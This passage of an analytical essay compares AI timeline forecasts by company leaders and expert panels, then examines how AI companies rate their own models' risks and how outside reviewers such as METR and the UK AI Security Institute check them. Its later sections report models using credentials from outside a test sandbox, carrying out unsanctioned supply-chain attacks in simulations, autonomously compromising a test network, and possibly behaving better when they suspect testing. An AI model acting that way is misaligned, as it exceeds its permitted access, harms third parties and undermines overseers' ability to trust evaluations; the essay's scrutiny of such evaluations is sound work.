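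The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts something narrower. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

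Older surveys show how much forecasts can depend on definitions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date for AI outperforming humans at all tasks was 2047. The median date for automating all human jobs was 2116, 69 years later, even though jobs consist of tasks. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the 2116 date against the company leaders.

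| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2024 | AI surpasses any single human | End of 2025 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
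| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, LEAP's definition | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, LEAP's definition | 2050 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | All tasks | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | All jobs | 2116 |

An Automated Coder could exist years before an AI that outperforms lawyers and accountants, so Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 and the panel's of 2050 could both be right. Amodei's forecast and LEAP's are harder to reconcile because both are about AI that is better than people at most kinds of work.

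### What insiders know and what they gain

Forecasting powerful AI within a few years helps a company raise money and recruit, so the commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* considers the leaders' statements weak evidence. Some of their forecasts are less obviously good for business. Amodei, for example, warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, though even that warning makes the product sound powerful.

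Two LEAP surveys show how much early access to models can help forecasters. In the first, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, so this meant five correct answers. The second survey concerned METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

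Staff at the two companies could have known about these models months earlier. Such early knowledge helps a great deal with a forecast about next winter but much less with one about 2050.

LEAP's experts have less at stake in any one company, but their forecasts can still affect their careers and reputations. An economist who predicts explosive growth risks looking foolish to other economists, and superforecasters have their records to protect. The AI Futures Project also has a reputation to protect, because *AI 2027* made it known for predicting fast progress.

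Anthropic has tried to measure how insiders' expectations differ from the public's. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of 1,334 Anthropic staff surveyed in August 2026 expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 American adults surveyed that month. In a September poll of 7,613 adults, 44% expected this.

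The two groups agreed much more about the present. About a quarter of each thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. For 2027 the shares were about 90% and 38%. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about today's systems. But staff may have been thinking of released models when they answered about the present, and their inside knowledge may mostly concern how fast models are improving.

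Experience of using AI probably explains part of the gap. Among Americans who never use AI at work, 28% thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users and 96% of Anthropic staff. Selection may explain some of the rest, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to join an AI company.

Staff answering an internal poll expected very fast progress too, though they had less reason to impress investors than a chief executive on stage. This suggests that Amodei believes roughly what he says in public. It doesn't show that he is right, since staff also have a stake in the company.

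LEAP, by contrast, found no systematic differences between its groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies. Even if those 20 had all given higher forecasts than the other 56, the industry group's median would have moved only to about the 68th percentile of the other 56 forecasts, so LEAP could easily miss a difference as large as the one in Anthropic's survey.

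Part of that difference comes from the survey method. Anthropic's researchers inferred expected economic growth in 2030 from people's other answers, and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives the medians as 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. When a separate study, described below, asked members of the public directly about average growth over the five years to 2030, their median was 2.4%. The periods differ slightly, but ordinary Americans have no stake that would explain the three-point gap between the two public medians. Anthropic's method probably overstates the staff's expectations too, though it is unlikely to account for the whole difference between staff and public.

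### Insiders' numbers in an outsider's model

Companies' private information also enters outside forecasts. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple model of when an Automated Coder will arrive, which uses three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding now (the uplift, u), how long the quantity u − 1 takes to double (D), and the uplift an Automated Coder would give (U). The waiting time is

months = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

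Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20. The quantity u − 1 must grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The model's date is therefore May 2028.

The current uplift, u, is hard to establish. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that sometimes barred them from using it. The model gives September 2027 with u = 4 and May 2029 with u = 1.2, so the choice of source changes the forecast date by 20 months.

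Lifland and colleagues point out that exaggeration by the staff need not distort the doubling time. If employees always report three times the true value of u − 1, the ratio between an earlier and a later figure is still correct. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the trend in an interested party's reports than from their level, as long as the exaggeration stays constant.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

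Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped review a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents were far from typical. Most followed the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans to exist by 2030. The last column, calculated from Epoch's figures, shows the improvement in the median forecast as a share of the actual improvement.

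| Test | Score when surveyed | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

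The median forecast was close on most tests. Two of these were easier to forecast because OpenAI's o3 model raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench around the time of the survey. The median was furthest off on Cybench. Many respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. That incentive turned out to be weaker than they thought, so correcting for it made their forecasts worse.

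The forecasters were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was already out of date, but this explains only a small part of the error, because even tripling the more accurate baseline of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results a year ahead about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Accuracy on these short-term forecasts is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term date to trust.

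### Panels against company leaders

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months.

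FrontierMath is his clearest example. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

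AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. If that probability is spread evenly across the years, it implied about a 5% chance by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

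The time-horizon forecasts suggest one reason panels were slow. LEAP's experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the last eight months of 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. Yet their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies about three years per doubling after 2026. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies about 20 months. Both groups expected progress to slow sharply almost as soon as the survey was over. The trend may slow eventually, but forecasters who predict an imminent slowdown in every survey will usually give forecasts that are too low.

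The panels' forecasts have moved closer to those of company leaders. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Superforecasters were slightly more conservative than experts in LEAP's first surveys, and they now give earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

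Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Todd has some stake in the conclusion that AI was underrated, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also scores his own forecasts and finds that they were too slow as well. Lifland and colleagues grade their own scenario too, and say that events are moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 27 to 34 months.

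### Two predictions and their wording

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed.

The size of Amodei's error depends on whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) gives the share of new code that AI generated as over 30% at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft, so if he meant the whole industry, his forecast of 90% was about 60 percentage points too high. Amodei later put the share at Anthropic at 70–80%. If he meant only his own company, he was off by 10 to 20 points, and AI might have reached 90% there a few months late. But Intelligibberish describes Anthropic's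 figure as code written with AI assistance, and when an engineer accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it, it isn't obvious who wrote the result. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* reasonably concluded that Amodei was probably wrong, but that the true share may have been quite high.

OpenAI, by contrast, says it met its forecast. Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 announcement defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

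In support of the claim, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), though this measures effort rather than useful results. However, agents rarely did high-level planning. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* adds that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful runs.

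An intern also needs supervision, so OpenAI's verdict is fair under its own definition. If Altman had promised a system that usually finishes a day's research without help, the same evidence would show that OpenAI had missed its target. He could hardly have been wrong in any case, because a plausible event may still not happen. The intern was also a company goal, so OpenAI chose how much effort to put into reaching it and then judged whether it had succeeded. NASA's managers treated a design goal for the Shuttle as an estimate without checking it, whereas OpenAI at least published data that outsiders can use to dispute its verdict.

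### How much the record proves about bias

The evidence that the leaders had better information and the panels were biased towards caution is weaker than one would expect from the number of examples.

The examples share a cause, which is that the faster progress that began in 2024 continued. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would, and that many of his own forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend raised scores in mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so these successes provide little more evidence than one success would. The same is true of the four AI results in the existential-risk tournament.

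A company leader who always predicts fast progress, for whatever reason, will look accurate when progress is fast. To tell whether the forecasts reflect information or bias, a reader would need a period in which AI progress slowed and insiders could see the slowdown coming. If their public forecasts stayed high, their stake in the company would be the more likely explanation.

Leaders' track records also depend on which of their predictions are counted. The AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026 only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, and three of the four misses came from Amodei, Musk and Altman. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make the leaders look worse than a list of everything they said. A company's list of its own successes would be biased in the other direction. Todd's rule that six months means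 six to 18 months also depends on which predictions are chosen.

Company leaders also revise their forecasts. In January 2026, Musk moved his date from 2025 to 2026. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that in mid-2023 Amodei expected something much like AGI in two to three years, or late 2025 or 2026. By January 2025 he said 2026 or 2027. These delays are small, but a reader who scores only the latest version of a forecast will miss them.

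### What LEAP's panellists were answering

LEAP's questions can mislead too. One offers only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected in November 2025 that this is already a lot of progress, and that someone who expected very little had no way to say so.

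One of the report's authors replied that panellists choose the scenario that matches reality best, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. He said a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers less careful, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. This is a fair defence of the question, but readers still can't tell from the share for "slow" how many panellists expect stagnation and how many expect a very useful assistant.

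A second criticism was that the institute first reported the 23% for "rapid" progress as a probability, when it was the predicted share of the panel that would choose "rapid". A panellist should answer 40% if she is certain that 40% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", but also if she sees a 40% chance that all of them will and a 60% chance that none will. The same answer could therefore mean that she expects a split panel or a clear outcome that she can't yet predict. The author defended treating the answers as probabilities, but the institute changed the wording. LEAP's AGI question also depends on a future vote of the panel, but its panellists did give a probability.

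### Whether the dispute is about AI or about the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios to find out whether economists with different growth forecasts disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The researchers asked each person to estimate the probability of each scenario, growth in each scenario and growth overall.

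The method relies on a standard identity. If Y is growth and S is the scenario,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. Karger and colleagues then divide each term into the forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For economists' forecasts of average growth in the five years to 2030, the total standard deviation was 1.49 percentage points, and the variance divided like this:

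| | Own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about growth within a given scenario. Even large differences over which scenario is likely hardly change the growth forecast, because the median forecasts are close together, at 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The pattern is similar for labour-force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario is likely accounts for 0.2%.

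The 0.3% figure for disagreement about AI is probably too low, because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed a lot about how likely those two were. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The calculation counts that disagreement as economic, even though it is about AI. By a rough estimate from the published quartiles, it makes up about 2% of the total variance. If it is counted as disagreement about AI instead, disagreement about economics is still roughly six times as large.

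Differences between groups were small. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all had medians of 2.4% or 2.5% for growth to 2030, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found more disagreement across its wider set of questions. Disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation there, and individuals' own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

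These results may not apply to the company leaders. The study's 27 AI industry professionals were research and engineering staff, and only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in their pooled distributions, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. The cap matters because the effect of a disagreement about AI progress on growth forecasts depends on how much growth people expect that progress to bring. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth for someone who thinks such progress means growth of 3.3%, but more than two points for someone who thinks it means 20%. Among people who expect growth that high, the disagreement really would be about how fast AI improves.

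### Combining a leader's date with the panel's

Here is one way to use both kinds of forecast to estimate whether AI will be better than people at most non-physical work by the end of 2030. The calculation treats Amodei's description and LEAP's definition as the same event, which makes the forecasts seem more comparable than they are.

The latest date in Amodei's January 2025 forecast was the end of 2027, three years away. Todd's rule multiplies a leader's predicted delay by between 1 and 3, which would put the event between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. If every factor in that range is equally likely, the event has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, which corresponds to a factor of 2. LEAP's medians imply about a 20% chance by 2039, or about 7% by the end of 2030 if that chance is spread evenly over the years from May 2026.

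| Weight on Amodei | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The weight matters more than the pooling method, and it can't be determined from the record. The stretch factor is nearly as uncertain. If it could be anything from 1 to 5, Amodei's adjusted forecast drops from 50% to 25%, and the equal-weight linear pool from 29% to 16%. Todd's rule also comes from predictions about the next few months, where an event forecast to take six months that takes up to 18 is up to a year late. If leaders' forecasts are late by a year at most, however long the horizon, Amodei's event would arrive by the end of 2028 and his adjusted forecast for 2030 would be 100%.

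The panel's dates could also be corrected, since AI improved on benchmarks faster than the panel forecast. Halving the time until each date would raise the panel's 7% to about 14% and the equal-weight linear pool to 32%. This correction is harder to justify, because the panels' worst errors were on tests of ability, whereas LEAP's definition requires AI to do nearly every kind of office work at a reasonable cost.

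The adjusted forecast will also change as time passes without the event. Under the original range of 1 to 3, if the event has not occurred by the end of 2028, factors below 1.33 are ruled out and the chance of it occurring by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 40%. If it still has not occurred a year later, the chance falls to 25%.

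## AI companies' own risk assessments and outside reviewers

Outsiders can check a company leader's forecast of powerful AI once the date has passed, but they can seldom check the company's rating of its own model's risk this way, because a rating such as "low" is not a number and the company holds most of the evidence. In 2026 outside reviewers, some with access to the companies' private data, published several assessments of such ratings.

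### How a developer rates its own model

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the kinds of catastrophe they worry about. For each kind, the framework sets a threshold for how capable a model can be before the company takes stronger precautions. Before a release, staff test the model against the thresholds, often with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They then judge how much risk remains with the precautions in place.

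Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had passed the first, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not passed the second, which would require it to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

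Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, on eight claims, since no test score settles the question. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that precautions would probably stop most of the harm if such misalignment existed. Several of the eight claims would have to be wrong at once for a catastrophe to occur.

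As with the Shuttle's paired seals, this is reassuring only if the failures are independent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could lead Anthropic both to underestimate its covert abilities and to miss hidden misalignment. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing as a limitation of its argument.

Much of the evidence is available only inside the company. Anthropic has benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how its models behaved in training, logs from monitoring its staff's use of them, and staff opinions about how much the models help. Outsiders can test a released model, but they need the company's help to test one without safeguards or to learn how a model behaves in the company's own systems.

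### Pressures on the rating

A high risk rating can delay a release and may attract regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening their cyber safeguards. In a reply reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he estimated that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. He also said that competitors advertise their looser restrictions on biology.

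Other pressures push ratings up. A company that sells security tools benefits when people hear that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, and one that wants stricter rules for the industry can cite its own alarming results. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to disclose risks, because American securities law can make them liable for leaving important ones out of a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

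How much pressure a company is under to understate a risk depends on what a high rating obliges it to do. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework behind its ratings. Under the new version, the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This gives Anthropic less reason to understate a risk, but an accurate rating may also have less effect on what the company does.

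### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when it unveiled the model on 3 September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to Mathrubhumi, the rating means that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance, and OpenAI delayed public access because of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the claim on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI saw this behaviour as supporting OpenAI's rating of both models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

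GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. At 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate below about 78% on this network, but it is much weaker evidence about other networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats that nobody was defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also thought a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

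The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both evaluators' results make a much lower rating hard to defend, but they don't show that the model can break into any well-protected system.

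AISI could have an interest in alarming results, since they make its work look more important, but its forecasts have underestimated AI models' cyber ability. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had also raised its forecasts throughout the year and still found them too low. If AISI were exaggerating the danger, its forecasts would probably have been too high.

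Outside tests gave less support to OpenAI's account of how the model behaves. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra excelled at "respecting task boundaries" (quoted in Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). In simulations that AISI reported in September, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had a commercial reason to claim both high ability and good conduct, since both make a product attractive, but the outside evidence supported only the claim of high ability.

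### Anthropic's "low" ratings

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research and development at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

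In November Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. It had run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment). The model could solve most of the tasks only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

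The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. If it suspected a test in half the scenarios and always behaved well in those, its rate of bad behaviour in the others would be 6.2%. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before release. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Because that finding concerns the model's ability to do research, it offers little support for the separate judgement that the model is unlikely to misbehave.

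METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which gives a better view of the company's reasoning. The first of these reviews was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the three in the table followed in 2026.

| Section reviewed | Main evidence METR used | Rating | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D, February report | The report, some private material and later public evidence | Agreed with "very low" | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
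| Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed with "low" | Questions about method |
| R&D, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low | A warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

In the first of these, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey about how useful its model was had too few respondents and answer options to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the rating. It agreed because its own tests pointed to low risk, as did the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. The review also led Anthropic to plan changes, and given these, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no remaining objection to how the evidence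 was presented.

The review of misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was less thorough, relying only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, when a company can veto reviews, readers cannot tell whether the published ones are typical of all those it received.

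These agreements are also easier to reach than they look, because "low" has no stated probability. Anthropic could mean one chance in 100 and METR one in 10,000 without either noticing. In the cheap-talk model, a biased sender and a wary receiver end up communicating in a few broad categories like "low". The reviewers' objections are more informative than their agreement with the label.

### A factor of two

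The most informative dispute concerned a numerical threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a warning level for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this level when two conditions hold. The company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

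Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and that a factor above two seemed plausible. This is rare direct evidence of a difference between what an organisation believed and what it published.

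After seeing the private report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and had about 15 interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

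Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos 5.2 in November was 1.88, where 2 would mean that progress had doubled. The company refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the result varied, and 32 of the refits gave at least 2. If those refits are a fair guide, there was about a one in three chance that progress had already doubled.

Whether to raise a warning at those odds depends on the costs of each mistake. If p is the chance that the threshold has been crossed, a company that wants the lowest expected cost should raise the warning when

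p × cost of a missed warning > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If the probability that the danger is real is 0.32, a warning is justified when missing it would be more than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. That is a modest requirement for an early warning about a possible catastrophe. A company will tend to want stronger evidence if it bears the losses from a false alarm itself while the public bears most of the harm from a missed warning.

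The definition also leaves room for disagreement. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If overall progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times. Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much AI speeds up research, but the first condition in its policy is about overall progress. Overall progress could therefore cross the threshold even if AI alone contributes a factor of less than two.

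Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, as did thezvi. Anthropic said in its system card that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but the day after releasing the model it told investors in an updated prospectus that the company had met it. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The two statements can be reconciled because the policy also covers expected progress, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the warning to investors.

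METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. According to thezvi, it is plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay below the safety threshold of two. There is no direct evidence of this, and releasing a weaker model may be what a safety threshold should encourage. But a weaker release would do little to reduce the research risk if staff kept using the stronger version internally.

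### What outsiders could see, and what readers could

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and how much its conclusions depended on it, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

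Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to justify hiding embarrassing evidence. A second reviewer with the same access, such as a government body, could check METR's conclusions without making the secrets public.

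METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. A hostile reviewer might not be invited back, which gives METR a reason to be polite. Its donors may care more about AI risk than the average person does, which could make its reviews harsher. Its 2026 reviews accepted Anthropic's ratings but criticised the case for them, so they do not lean consistently in either direction.

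### Asking experts for probabilities of harm

A rating is easier to dispute when it comes with a probability. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They gave estimates under different conditions, and the table shows the experts' medians.

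| Condition | Chance in a year | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The baseline comes first because people find it hard to say how much AI adds to a risk they have not yet estimated. The second question specifies a test result so that everyone imagines AI of roughly the same ability, and the third adds the precautions. By these medians, the precautions would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds.

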